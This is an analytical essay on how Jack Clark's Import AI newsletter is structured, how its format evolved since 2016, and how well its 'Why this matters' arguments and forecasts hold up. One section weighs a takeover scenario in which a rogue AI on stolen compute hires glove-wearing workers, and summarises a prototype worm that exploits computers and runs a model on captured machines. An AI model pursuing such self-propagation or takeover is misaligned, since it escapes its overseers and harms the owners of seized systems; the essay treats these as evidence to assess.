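# Import AI: how Jack Clark's newsletter is built and written

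## What is Import AI, and how is an issue put together?

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research and policy. Jack Clark started it in August 2016 while working as a technology journalist. He continued it as policy director of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and now writes it as a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude. By late 2026 he had reached issue 480, an average of about nine issues every ten weeks. The issues appear on Clark's website and on Substack, a newsletter platform. Paying subscribers can comment and see some essays early.

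A 2018 biography of Clark in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives puts the readership at more than ten thousand experts around the world, and the biography on Import AI's website puts it at 70,000 readers a week. Both figures are round, and neither biography specifies whether it counts subscribers or people who open the email. Clark explains the newsletter's purpose on the subscription page, where he writes that the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. He believes that if this happens, societies will build what they need to stay stable through a period of great change. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, tends to ignore future-facing hype from AI labs but takes Clark more seriously than many other sources because of Import AI.

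### From the greeting to the sign-off

*Import AI 480* contains four items and a short story. An item is one entry, usually about a single paper, product, report or company. Issue #479 also has four items and a story, and #478 has five items and a story. Together, the three issues provide thirteen items for checking which features are habits and which are chance.

Clark titles each issue with three of its topics, in this case space economies, AI for science and a sensor glove from Meta. Across the three issues, the titles leave out four of the thirteen items, and the order in the title of #480 does not match the order inside. Clark then opens with the same greeting each time. He welcomes readers to a newsletter about AI research, says it runs on arXiv (the free repository where researchers post papers, mostly before peer review), cappuccinos and feedback from readers, and asks them to subscribe.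 Regular readers skim this, but a newcomer might want more, because there is no editor's note or summary of the week before the first headline.

Headlines are one line long and end in a colon. Ten of the thirteen contain a full statement, so someone who reads only the headline still learns a claim, for example that agents can build programs from scratch. The deck line, a phrase between two ellipses, sits under the headline and adds what the headline lacks. Sometimes that is a number and sometimes it is a joke, as when Clark likens securing AI agents to "catching greased pigs". He uses the deck line more seriously in the item on building industry on the Moon. His headline says that a self-sustaining space economy is cheaper than you think, and he mentions only in the deck line that the paper behind this claim dates from 2016.

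The body opens with a paragraph or two on who published what, then divides into labelled paragraphs. "What they did" is the stock label, but Clark writes most labels to fit the item, and some state the finding. "$135k for math formalization" introduces a paragraph on what Resolution, an AI safety startup, spent in about a week when its agents turned a known theorem into 600,000 lines of computer-checkable proof. The labels help readers find the parts that interest them, especially in long items such as the one on the Moon, which runs to roughly a thousand words. Clark also adds his own arithmetic in that item's labelled paragraphs. The NASA researchers put the starting equipment at between 12 and 41 tonnes, and Clark estimates that getting it to the Moon on SpaceX's Starship would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices.

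Much of the body is quotation. Clark introduces a point in a clause, then quotes the source for the detail. The first item of #480 covers a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Its "What they did" paragraph consists entirely of sentences from the blog of Physical Superintelligence, the startup whose AI system found the proof. The quotation marks help careful readers by showing exactly where the source stops and Clark starts. But quoting also brings in the source's opinion of its own work, such as the startup's claim that the question is among the most fundamental in quantum computing.

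Each of the thirteen items has a paragraph headed "Why this matters". In ten of them, a tagline follows the heading after a dash and states the conclusion in a few words, such as "fighting agents is very difficult". A reader could skim an issue in a minute by reading only the headlines and taglines. This works less well when the tagline is cryptic. "Hand-by-wire", in the item on Meta's glove, means little until you read the paragraph below it, where Clark imagines a rogue AI system paying people to wear such gloves and do physical work for it.

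The item closes with a "Read more" line, or a variant such as "Read the paper", which gives the source's title and, in brackets, its publisher or type. This line is the quickest way to find out what kind of evidence an item rests on. Four of the thirteen items link to papers on arXiv, eight to something a company published about its own work, and one to a report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, a US military intelligence service. So the greeting's claim that the newsletter runs on arXiv is rather out of date, at least for these three issues.

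A row of three asterisks separates the items. Clark writes no transitions between them, and they make sense in any order.

Tech Tales, a science fiction story of a few hundred words, follows the last item. Clark separates it from the news with a heading, a title and a line in square brackets that gives the setting. The story in #480 is about a therapist machine that perceives each client as a shape in a high-dimensional space and gives advice to nudge the shape towards something more harmonious. The machine has a therapist machine of its own, and thousands of people study that second machine's mind for a living. Each story is followed by a list headed "Things that inspired this story". In #480 Clark lists therapy, the oversight of automated systems, and spies and double agents, which shows readers that the story is about supervision at least as much as therapy. The list in #479 also serves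 as a set of recommendations, with novels by Iain M. Banks and Hermann Hesse alongside the game SimCity. The issue ends with "Thanks for reading!"

Clark sometimes sets the pattern aside for something longer. In #477, the usual greeting and a short introduction are followed by a lecture he gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026.

### The Core Automation item, line by line

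The final item of #480 is just under 400 words long and contains nearly every part described above. According to the headline, a company named Core Automation wants to stitch "compute islands" together. Most readers will not know the company's phrase, so the deck line explains that a startup is trying distributed training.

The first sentence introduces the company, which senior people from OpenAI and Google founded, and mentions its post. In the second, Clark explains to lay readers that distributed training means training an AI system across several data centers, sometimes with different chips and different connections between them. He says in the same sentence that this matters because, as the technique matures, more people get a chance to build powerful systems without running one gigantic data center. This is the only explanation for non-specialists in the item, and it gives them enough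 to follow the argument but not the engineering.

The engineering starts under "What they did". Core Automation trained a model with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on two clusters of chips some 9,000 miles apart. One cluster had 160 Nvidia B300 chips in the United States and the other had 160 GB300 chips in Asia. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Clark repeats the company's figure of 32-fold sparsity without comment; it usually means that about one in 32 sub-networks processes any given piece of text. The two sites also differed in how they divided the work among their chips and in how much data they processed at a time, which matters because a startup that rents whatever chips it can find has little use for a method that needs two identical sites.

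Clark next gives the central fact, which is that the two sites synchronized every 50 steps. A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters. Inside a single data center, the chips normally agree on each adjustment before they move on to the next. Over 9,000 miles this would leave expensive hardware waiting for data, so each site works alone for a while and the two then reconcile their versions. Core Automation also split the model into fragments and staggered their exchange across the 50-step window, which avoids one large burst of traffic. Clark reports the interval and the staggering, largely in the company's words, but leaves out the reason for them. He also mentions that each site used a variant of Distributed Shampoo, without explaining it. Shampoo is an optimizer, the procedure that works out how to change the parameters at each step. Engineers will recognize the name, and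 other readers can skip it and still follow the rest.

Clark then points out that this is not the largest model anyone has trained in a distributed way, since Covenant's had 72 billion parameters, and he adds "#449" in brackets. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps a copy of Clark's home page, lists issue #449 under 16 March 2026, with a 72B distributed training run in the issue's title. Clark's brief aside keeps readers from mistaking the new model for a record and tells them where to read more. The comparison is rough, however, because it uses total parameter counts, and a sparse model uses only a fraction of its total on any one piece of text.

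Clark gives most of his own views on the news in the same paragraph. He finds it notable that a company that had been very quiet chose to speak up about this subject. He thinks this is likely a sign that distributed training will be relevant to future large-scale runs, and that newer startups have trouble buying computing power in large blocks. In the next paragraph, on training in orbit, Clark includes the company's caution as well as its ambition. A first step would be a small model spread over a few satellites, and a trillion-parameter run in space is "much further off".

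The "Why this matters" passage that follows is surprising because it has no tagline and Clark wrote only three of its words, "the authors write". The other 47 are quoted from Core Automation. In one sentence, the company says the biggest bottleneck is power, grid equipment and land, not chips. In the other, it says most organizations can't combine scattered compute into a single valuable training run. The reader has to infer the connection, which is that shortages of power and land are one reason compute is scattered.

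This is the only one of the thirteen "Why this matters" passages that consists wholly of quotation, and the effect is unfortunate. The company works on joining islands of compute, so it has an obvious interest in describing the lack of connections between them as the bottleneck. Readers who jump from the headline to "Why this matters", as the layout encourages, will find the company's pitch where they expect Clark's judgment. His judgment appears two paragraphs earlier, under a label that suggests only a description.

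The item also leaves out the results. Clark gives the model's size, the distance, the hardware and the schedule, but no figures for how good the model was, how it compared with one trained at a single site, or how much time the long link added. A reader who wants to know whether the method works well would have to look elsewhere, starting with the company's post, which the "Read more" line points to.

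### How Clark chooses and writes

Clark's remarks about his own method are scattered, and several appear inside the items. In the one on Meta's glove, he says he has begun to find it helpful to ask of a research paper "how would an AI use this", which he compares to asking what an intelligence agency would do with the same findings. This partly explains why a paper about textile sensors appeared under a headline about superintelligence. He also reads well outside the field. He picked up the Defense Intelligence Agency's report on weapons in space, which is more than 100 pages long, because working in AI can be stressful and he sometimes relaxes by learning about horrors elsewhere.

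Clark does not seem to choose items for their novelty or importance as a scientific journal would judge them. The NASA paper was ten years old. In #478 he covers a researcher at the evaluation company Vals who used a team of AI agents to look for new magnetic semiconductors, and he says the work is not "a meaningful result in itself". He includes it because it shows agents, with some direction from a knowledgeable person, doing work that would once have taken teams of people months. He applies the same preference when deciding how much to explain. In the item on Resolution's theorem, he says he will skip the mathematics and concentrate on how the researcher organized the agents, since that has broader lessons.

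Clark gave his fullest account of an audience in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping*, a 2019 podcast interview recorded while he was at OpenAI. He called himself a translator and said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He said companies usually send someone who speaks policy, who then consults someone at head office who speaks tech, and neither ends up as well informed as they could be. He had found that policy people think four or five years ahead but rarely hear a coherent technical description of what those years will bring.

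Newsletters were part of his answer. Clark told 80,000 Hours that political staffers in every country he had visited had mentioned needing more to read on AI, and he urged listeners to write for them, though he admitted he was biased. He advised choosing a narrow subject and summarizing it along with its relevance to policy. Doing so would also help writers calibrate their own thinking and make friends with people they might want to work with. A staffer could use the definition at the top of the Core Automation item and most "Why this matters" passages without reading anything in between. Clark probably wasn't writing for staffers when he mentioned Distributed Shampoo, so Import AI seems to have kept at least two audiences, with labels that help each find the relevant paragraphs.

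The interview also shows that Clark has not always written every word of the newsletter. At the time, Matthew van der Merwe contributed a policy section. Clark believed he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford. The subscription page now names only Clark. In the introduction to his Bangkok lecture, Clark again described himself as a "translator", but also as a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. He added that speeches like that one draw heavily on the newsletter, so he still uses the weekly writing in his work with policymakers, much as he had recommended in 2019.

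He has also talked about what readers want from writers now that AI can produce text. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he predicted that people will prefer media fronted by other people, even if those people use other means to make it, and will want "a kernel of humanity" in much of it. He was speaking of media in general, not Import AI, but the newsletter has plenty of that humanity. The item on space weapons begins with the musicians Clark listens to when he is sad, and a sentence about robots in the item on lunar industry ends with a comma instead of a period.

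## How did the format change between 2016 and 2026?

Clark sent out Issue 1 on 1 August 2016. It has eight short notes and fewer than 400 words, including the greeting and sign-off, which is about the length of the Core Automation item in #480. It has no deck lines, commentary label, "Read more" lines or story. Clark puts jokes in the middle of the news. He writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control superintelligent machines, has accomplished a lot in the past year, then says its greatest achievement is the term "Vingean Reflection". Clark still lists three topics in the title and thanks people for reading at the end, as he did in Issue 1.

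Most of the current layout was introduced between October 2017 and February 2018. The table compares seven issues. The newsletter was weekly at first (#29 came out on 13 February 2017, 28 weeks after Issue 1), and the months given for #59 to #129 are estimates that assume it stayed weekly.

| Issue | Date | Items | Deck lines | Commentary label | Source line | Closing story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
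| #1 | August 2016 | 8 notes | None | None | None | None |
| #59 | September 2017 | 7 | None | "What we learned", once | "Read more here", all items | Yes |
| #69 | November 2017 | 8 | All items | None | "Read more" or similar, 7 items | Yes |
| #79 | January 2018 | 10 | All items | "What it means", once | "Read more", usually with publisher | Yes, with a note on what inspired it |
| #82 | February 2018 | 6, plus an OpenAI section | All items | "Why it matters", 4 items | "Read more", usually with publisher | Yes, with note |
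| #129 | January 2019 | 6, plus 2 by a guest | All of Clark's items | "Why this matters", 3 items; "Why it matters", 2 | "Read more", usually with publisher | Yes, with note |
| #480 | Autumn 2026 | 4 | All items | "Why this matters", all items | "Read more", with publisher or type | Yes, with note |

The number of items has fallen, though not steadily. Issue #62, from autumn 2017, had twelve items and a section on OpenAI, and #92, from the following spring, had nine. Issue #85 had five, which was typical by 2026, but at the time Clark warned readers that the issue was "somewhat abbreviated" because he had been traveling and had chosen sleep over reading papers.

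Part of the drop seems to come from Clark leaving out very short items. In #69 he covers Microsoft's addition of cars to its drone simulator in one sentence and a link. Nothing that brief appears in #478 to #480. He was already writing long items in early 2018, though, including several hundred words on a paper about where drivers look.

### How the notes became items

By the autumn of 2016 Clark was opening some notes with a small headline on the same line as the text. In #10 he introduces Google's collection of nine million links to labelled images with "Free data!", and in #30 he opens a note about a paper with "Half-price neural networks". By #29 he was also starting follow-on paragraphs with an ellipsis, which tied them to the note above.

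A year into the newsletter, in #59, headlines had their own lines, but most paragraphs still began with an ellipsis. Clark then moved the ellipses to the deck lines. Only one of the eight items in #66 has anything like a deck line, but in #69 all eight do, with ordinary paragraphs underneath. The change makes the body easier to read and gives the jokes a regular place. In #82, Clark jokes in a deck line that a collection of 2.9 million anime pictures "sure aint ImageNet", the standard image collection of the time, but is very large.

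Clark also used the new line to argue, so someone skimming #99 or #140 would see his concern along with the news. The first headline in #99 is about generating fraudulent web addresses with AI, and Clark adds in the deck line that the techniques for spotting such addresses can also produce them. In #140, he uses the line for an item on a collection of traffic videos to contrast safer transport with "far better surveillance systems".

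The source line changed over the same months. In #59 every item ends with a link, but none gives the publisher or type of source in brackets. In #79 nine of the ten items do, with labels such as "Arxiv", "CNBC" and "GitHub".

The Winograd Schema Challenge appears in the newsletter both before and after these changes. It tests whether a computer can work out whom or what a pronoun refers to, which people usually do by common sense. Clark covers it in about 50 words in Issue 1. He asks readers one of the questions, tells them they probably got it right, and says a computer would probably get it wrong.

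In #120, from November 2018, Clark returns to the Winograd challenge at roughly ten times the earlier length, covering a paper by researchers at McGill University and Microsoft. He explains the test, which has almost three hundred sentences, in one labelled paragraph and the experiment in the next, "Breaking Winograd with one trick". The researchers swapped the names in some of the sentences, so that, for example, Janie instead of Emma failed to pass the ball. A system that understood the original sentence should do equally well on the swapped one. Under "Results", Clark reports that a single language model's accuracy stayed stable, while combinations of models, which had led by a wide margin, fell to near chance on the swapped sentences.

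Clark says in the "Why it matters" passage that a top score on the test doesn't necessarily mean strong common sense, and that even designing a proper measure of common sense is hard. The 2016 note is funnier and takes seconds to read, but only the later item gives readers enough information to decide whether to be impressed when a company announces a high score.

### When "Why this matters" began

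Clark wrote about implications well before he had a standard label for them. In #66 he headed a paragraph "Fake News" and predicted that people would misuse better synthetic images. In #72 he asked "Why does that matter?" about Google's new AI chips, and in #76 he labelled one paragraph "Somewhat gloomy policy comment". These labels suited their items, but readers could not look for the same words each week.

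The label "Why it matters" does not appear in #59 or in any issue from #66 to #79. It appears repeatedly in #80, from early February 2018, so the regular feature probably began there. Clark applied it in that issue to subjects as different in weight as a National University of Mongolia paper on telling puppies from muffins, a popular internet joke, and DensePose, a Facebook system that builds three-dimensional models of people from photographs. The DensePose passage also has a tagline, "enabling real-time surveillance".

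Clark adopted both the tagline and the "Why it matters" label gradually. None of the "Why it matters" passages in #81, #82, #120 or #129 has a tagline, whereas most of the recent ones do. Across six issues from February to April 2018 (#81, #82, #85, #86, #87 and #92), he used the label in 17 of 40 items. In #120 and #129 he used it, in one wording or the other, in five of his six items per issue. By autumn 2026 he was using it in all of his items.

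Clark sometimes gave his opinion without labeling it. In #92 he argues against a new closed-access journal from the publisher of *Nature* because he thinks free access to papers has made it much easier for newcomers to enter the field. He also sometimes put the commentary early, as in #82, where he explains why a system for detecting dangerous web addresses matters before he explains how it works. This order suits readers who want only the conclusion, but it means readers see the praise before they know what the researchers did.

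In #81, Clark also tried an opposite label, adding "Why it might not matter" after the "Why it matters" paragraph in an item on Texygen, a set of tools for testing programs that generate text. There he says the methods assume less structure than many linguists think language has, so convincing text will probably need far more data or stronger built-in assumptions. It is a pity he did not keep this label, because it would have regularly given readers the case against a result in the place where they had learned to look for his judgment.

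The wording took longer to settle. Clark still wrote "Why it matters" in #110, #120 and #128. In #129, from January 2019, he used "Why this matters" for two datasets and a guide to using AI in healthcare, and "Why it matters" for two methods for automating parts of AI research. The two phrases have no obvious difference in purpose.

Clark may have picked up "Why this matters" from the guest who was then writing the newsletter's policy section, who used it in #120, before Clark did in #129. This is only a guess, because the guest wrote "Why it matters" in #129. The switch to "this" was complete by #478.

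### How Tech Tales began

The story has a clearer origin, because Clark put the idea to his readers, who voted for something "crazy&weird". He ran the first story in #17, in late November 2016 judging by the weekly count. Issue #19 had a story by a reader. Clark renamed the slot "Tech Micro Tales" in #21 and shortened that a week later to "Tech Tales", which is still its name.

"Micro" would soon have been misleading anyway. By late 2017 many of the stories ran to several hundred words. One of these, in #74, is about a father who takes his child to a zoo of virtual animals, where the longest queue is for a living warthog. Clark still wrote the story in #129, a weather report on propaganda that warns of political content moving between websites, in fewer than 150 words.

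The note on what inspired the story came later. The story in #59 has none, but Clark was adding one by #62. The early notes were mostly lists of technologies. In #71, after a story about a man whose AI assistant locks his fridge, Clark added a line for other inspirations and listed his "post-Thanksgiving belly". The next week, that line included dreams and the writer Jorge Luis Borges.

For a while the heading varied between "Technologies", "Concepts" and "Things that inspired this story". "Things" seems to have been standard from #81 onwards, and Clark could list research, novels and private jokes together under it. The story in #82 is a conversation among retired AI agents in a simulated game preserve. Its list includes both multi-agent systems and the talking spaceships of Iain M. Banks, whose novels Clark was still listing in #479.

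### Sections that came and went

"OpenAI Bits & Pieces" was a short section near the end of an issue, usually just before the story, with news from the company where Clark then worked. It appears, sometimes under a slightly different name, in seven of the fourteen issues from #66 to #79. Some entries are little more than a link to a paper. Others are about jobs, funding or Clark's own talks, and in #78 he uses "we" for OpenAI's engineers. The section was still there in #85, with an advertisement for paid study places for people from underrepresented groups, but not in #86, #87, #92, #120 or #129. Clark doesn't explain in those issues why he dropped it. The section helped readers by keeping some of his employer's news apart from the rest, and #480 has no equivalent for Anthropic.

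Clark kept other headings only as long as they were useful or amusing. In #68 and #70 he grouped several items under "The Department of Interesting AI Developments in China". For the World Economic Forum's 2018 meeting in Davos, he added a special report of three items on speeches and interviews. He also occasionally gave prizes for jargon and unnecessary acronyms, but the latest issues have none.

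The guest policy section was a larger change because it added a second writer. Matthew van der Merwe wrote it in #120 and #129, and was still contributing when Clark gave his 2019 interview to 80,000 Hours. Clark explained at the top of the section that van der Merwe had offered to write about policy and that Clark lightly edited his work, adding, "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me".

Van der Merwe used much the same layout as Clark, with labelled paragraphs and "Read more" lines but no deck lines. He also wrote in the first person, so anyone who missed the introduction could mistake his opinions for Clark's. In #120, for instance, van der Merwe discusses a survey in which several million people said whom a self-driving car should save, and he doubts that machine ethics should copy widely held public views.

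Clark also ran ads for a time. Issues #25, #65 and #67 each had a sponsored item. The last two promoted a conference on business automation in New Orleans, and #67 included a 20% discount code for Import AI readers. Clark began each item with the word "Sponsored", but he placed them between ordinary items and gave them the same ellipses, so someone reading quickly could mistake one for news. In #70 he looked for sponsors for a readers' meetup at NIPS, a large AI conference, and offered a logo link and a three-minute talk to anyone who would pay part of the bar bill. Issues #68 to #79 and #478 to #480 have no sponsored items.

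Clark now has a paid tier on Substack, which he describes as an experiment. He has also kept his own website, where the early issues are still available in their original form. Longer writing, such as the Bangkok lecture, now has its own place in the newsletter, and Clark labels the occasional essay inside an issue "Import A-Idea". In the early years, he marked big events by adding more short news, as in the Davos report or #19.5, an extra issue for the 2016 NIPS conference.

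## What do the "Why this matters" passages argue?

All 26 items in six issues of *Import AI* have a "Why this matters" passage, and 23 of those passages have a tagline. The three without one are among the thirteen passages in #478, #479 and #480. They are on Core Automation's distributed training, a speed test for AI systems called Realtime-Bench, and the magnet study by Vals. Clark gave every passage a tagline in the three older issues, which are #467, published a few months before #480 with five items, and #376 and #377, both from June 2024 with eight items in total.

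Clark uses the "Why this matters" label for different kinds of statements. He may read a result as a sign of a trend, predict that something will happen by a certain date, point out a limit of current systems, imagine a scenario, or play down a result's importance. Many passages do two of these. The difference matters because readers can check a stated limit against the paper in a few minutes, while a scenario may rest on things that no paper covers.

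### Trends, limits and modest results

Clark most often uses these passages to present one result as a sign of a wider change. At least six of the thirteen do this, including those on Google's world simulator Genie 4 and on Mirendil, a startup where a single researcher trained a coding model. The boldest example is in #480, where Clark follows the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with the tagline "we are in the singularity". He defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the advances.

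The item supports the first half of that definition. Physical Superintelligence's system had a complete proof on the third day and then improved the result twice, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted the final version. The item has no evidence about the second half, which would require knowing how long mathematicians take to absorb such a proof and whether results that nobody has understood are piling up. In the passage, Clark calls the research "a taste" of the singularity, a claim about as strong as one proof can support.

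Clark also uses "singularity" in more than one sense. In #467, he writes that economics will turn strange "as we get deeper into the singularity", and two items later his tagline is "the singularity could be delayed". The second passage is about whether AI systems can take over AI research. Researchers had given agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The authors rejected both, and Clark took this as a sign that today's systems are excellent engineers without much research creativity. Two papers are a small sample, though he points to an earlier Anthropic experiment with a similar outcome.

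The next item in #467 points the other way. An internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and Clark offers two readings. Either AI systems are starting to show creative intuition, or they can now solve very hard problems once people have set the direction. He doesn't choose between them, and the evidence in the item fits both.

In the #479 passage on Realtime-Bench, Clark says the benchmark's low scores show where agents will break. Its 50 tasks take place in games and on web pages that keep changing while the model thinks. He gives the best score in real time as 36%, against 70% or even 80% when the clock stops while the model thinks. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realtime-Bench* that the 36% is the share of tasks GPT-6 Astra completed in all three of its attempts. The best ordinary success rate was 44%. Astra also wasn't among the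 six models they ran with the clock paused, so Clark's comparison mixes different models. Comparing the same models under both conditions supports his point more strongly. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of tasks with the clock paused, but only 14% and 24% in real time.

But his headline, that language models are "very bad" at low-latency tasks, is too broad. Tang and colleagues also tested human volunteers, who completed 7.3% of the web tasks, while Astra completed 52.2%. The volunteers may have needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. In the games, people won easily, with 72.0% against 31.7% for the best agent. The line under Clark's headline warns that it will be a while before AI systems can "play games or do online auctions for you", but a live auction is one of the web tasks, where the best agent did far better than people.

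The models had other problems besides slowness. Tang and colleagues attributed 41% of the 2,326 failed runs to trouble with timing or keeping track of changes. Most of the rest were unfinished runs or mistakes in operating the interface. The models also received only one screenshot per second, so they could miss a quick change however fast they processed each one.

Clark rightly plays down the magnet result in the Vals item. The agents' own simulations suggested that the new compound's atoms would become randomly mixed at around 680 °C (950 K), but making such a material takes 900 to 1,300 °C. The other candidate came from a 1999 paper. Clark is less modest about his reason for covering the study, which is that agents can now replace months of teamwork. The item doesn't estimate how long a team would have needed for this project. Readers who have just seen him play down the result may be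 less inclined to question the larger claim.

### What the glove takeover would require

Meta's researchers built the Tactus glove to record how people handle objects, so that robots can learn from the recordings. *Tactus* (Guan, Granberry and colleagues, 2026) describes a thin knitted glove with 47 force sensors and 16 motion sensors. Five people completed all 23 test tasks while wearing it, taking 6% longer than with bare hands. In a test with three people, the glove could reliably detect a force of 0.59 newtons, roughly the weight of a hen's egg. With a camera, it located the fingertips relative to the wrist with an average error of about 11 mm after processing the whole recording, or 13 mm in real time.

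The glove also has weaknesses that Clark leaves out. The wearer recalibrates it at the start of each session by pressing on a reference sensor. Even then, Guan and colleagues found a median force error of 28% to 41% across the full pressure range. They got better results for light fingertip presses, using a model trained for them.

In Clark's scenario, a rogue AI system pays people to wear the gloves. The system runs on stolen computing power, directs their work live and collects the data for itself, all of which require more than the gloves.

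| What the scenario needs | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An AI system that keeps itself running on stolen computers | Researchers built a prototype worm that does this, which Clark covered in #467 |
| Goals of its own that call for physical work | Nothing in the item |
| Money, and people willing to take the job | Nothing in the item |
| A supply of gloves outside Meta | Guan and colleagues describe a research device and report wear tests on three gloves |
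| Wearers who recalibrate the glove every session and use a camera | Participants in Meta's tests |
| A way to send instructions back to the wearer | The glove only takes measurements, but a phone or earpiece would do |
| A robot or model that learns from the recordings | Guan and colleagues trained no robot, but cite earlier work that transferred human touch data to robots |

The worm is the best evidence for any of the steps outside Meta's own research. It used an openly available language model to find and exploit weaknesses in other computers, then ran the model on the machines it had captured. Clark multiplied its success rates at each stage and got about 37% for a full attack. But its makers supplied ready-made tools for copying itself and chose spreading as its goal, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI system would come to want workers.

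The glove adds least to the part of the scenario about directing people, since an AI system that could hire workers could also instruct them through an ordinary phone and watch through its camera. The glove is more useful for gathering data, because hands and objects block a camera's view just when contact matters most. This use is close to Meta's actual purpose, except that in the scenario an AI system employs the workers.

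Clark hedges in the passage by asking readers to "picture" the scenario, writing that "you might imagine" a rogue AI using such hardware, and adding that he is not endorsing this future. That last remark shows that he doesn't want it to happen, but not how likely he thinks it is. The headline has no hedge and describes Meta as building the hands a superintelligence "needs to take over the world". People who skim can tell that this is speculation only from the deck line, which mentions a "scifi takeover".

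Clark's habit of asking how an AI would use a paper explains much of this. Asking that helps him find possible uses but not judge how likely they are. He seems to ask it of the Defense Intelligence Agency's report in #479 too, where he ends the passage by wondering whether an AI might seize satellites and other space hardware in "some far-off future". That hedge is more useful because it gives readers at least a rough idea of how far away he thinks this is.

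### What would prove the ProgramBench forecast wrong?

In #478, Clark expects AI systems to saturate ProgramBench by the end of 2027. In this benchmark, a model gets a working program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Each program typically has several hundred tests, which the model never sees, and counts as "resolved" only if the model's version passes all of them.

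*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in May, and none resolved a single program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, "almost resolved" 3% of the programs, meaning it passed at least 95% of each one's tests. One of the benchmark's creators said in an interview published by Snorkel AI that GPT-5.5 later became the first model to resolve one, a terminal animation called cmatrix. By #478, Claude Opus 5.5 had resolved 37 programs (18.5%) and almost resolved 141 (70.5%). Clark reported no newer score in #479 or #480.

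Clark helpfully defines "saturated" as a very high score on the resolved measure, and he allows that errors in the benchmark may keep the top score below 100%. But he gives no number. A best score of 60% at the end of 2027 would prove him wrong and 95% would prove him right, but at 80% he and a critic could both claim to be right. A threshold of, say, 90% would have avoided this.

The forecast also depends on progress speeding up. Models went from resolving none of the 200 programs to resolving 37 in a little under six months. At that average pace, they would resolve about 130, or 65%, by the end of 2027. There is a decent case for expecting faster progress, since Opus 5.5 was already within 5% of a perfect score on another 104 programs. But the remaining tests could be the hardest. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so "almost resolved" may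 overstate a model's success.

The highest possible score depends partly on whether the tests are fair. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that relied on a command missing from the documentation, but some programmers who have looked at the tests say that those for a genetic sequence analysis tool rely on two such commands. A few faulty tasks would hardly affect the forecast, but many would make it harder to judge what counts as a "very high" score.

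In the same passage, Clark also predicts that in 2027 AI systems will build "huge amounts of software" from start to finish on their own. This would be hard to disprove, because he doesn't say how much is huge or who would measure it. ProgramBench is only partial evidence for it, because a model taking the test can run the original program at any time to check what the new one should do, and people who want new software rarely have a finished copy to consult.

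The item has two smaller problems. Clark rounds 18.5% up to 20% in the passage, which makes the rise look slightly steeper. His "Read more" line links to the May paper, which predates the new score, so readers can't use it to check whether Opus 5.5 worked under the original limits of 1,000 steps and six hours per program.

### How older predictions turned out

In #16, from November 2016, Clark discussed the venture capitalist Keith Rabois's prediction that AI would soon write screenplays and articles that nobody could tell from human work. Clark thought this unlikely in the short or medium term. He argued that a good language system would have to tie words to a great deal of knowledge about the world, which experts call grounding, and wrote, "We aren't there yet". He invited AI researchers to take Rabois up on a $1,000 bet.

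He was right about the short term. A month later, in #21, Clark covered a startup whose software could write coherent sentences but struggled with paragraphs. The medium-term prediction has held up less well. In 2025, Clark reported in *Import AI 414* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at persuading others, towards both correct and false answers. That experiment doesn't settle the bet, because it tested persuasion rather than screenwriting, but it suggests that he underestimated how far AI could get with language in nine years.

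Clark made the opposite mistake with images. In #21, after seeing how quickly computer-generated pictures had improved, he bet that by December 2017 the world would be "dominated by (cherry-picked) fake imagery" as well as fake written news. He added, "Up next: videos". The pictures did improve, and the face-swapped videos known as deepfakes began to spread online in late 2017, but fake images did not dominate the news that December. Clark was still predicting their misuse in #66, about a month before his deadline.

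The voice-cloning forecast in #377 was safer. Microsoft had built VALL-E 2, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, and had no plans to release it. Clark argued that showing something can be done is sometimes enough to spread a technology, and he expected someone to use the capability soon. He was right that withholding one system wouldn't keep cloned voices out of use, but in a broad sense people were already using the capability. In January 2024, five months earlier, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary.

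Clark made a less famous prediction in #18, that only one or two of the software frameworks for building neural networks would end up in wide use. He named Microsoft's CNTK, Google's TensorFlow and Amazon's MXNet as contenders. Ten years later, when he described Mirendil's model in #478, he mentioned PyTorch and JAX. He was about right on the number, though neither was on his list.

These are a few chosen cases from ten years of issues, so they give no overall accuracy rate. They include errors in both directions, which counts against the idea that Clark simply expects everything to happen too soon. In #480 he reviews someone else's forecast and points out that the 2016 NASA paper on lunar industry underestimated AI by expecting human-level robots only in 2050. He doesn't revisit any of his own old forecasts in the three latest issues.

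He did so at length in June 2024, five years after OpenAI first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Willison (2024), who recommended the essay on his blog, noted that a model of that class now cost about $20 to train. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to investing, where you can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. He had lost confidence in anyone's ability to say when worries like those about GPT-2 would come true, though he had not decided that the worries were foolish.

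This changed his view of policy. In a passage quoted in *gpt2 five years on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Clark says it is better to push for a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" than to bet confidently on one future. He also worries that proposals built around risk tend to give regulators a lot of power, which governments are slow to give up. The ProgramBench forecast is the sort of confident bet he warns against, though a wrong guess about a benchmark does far less harm than a badly timed law.

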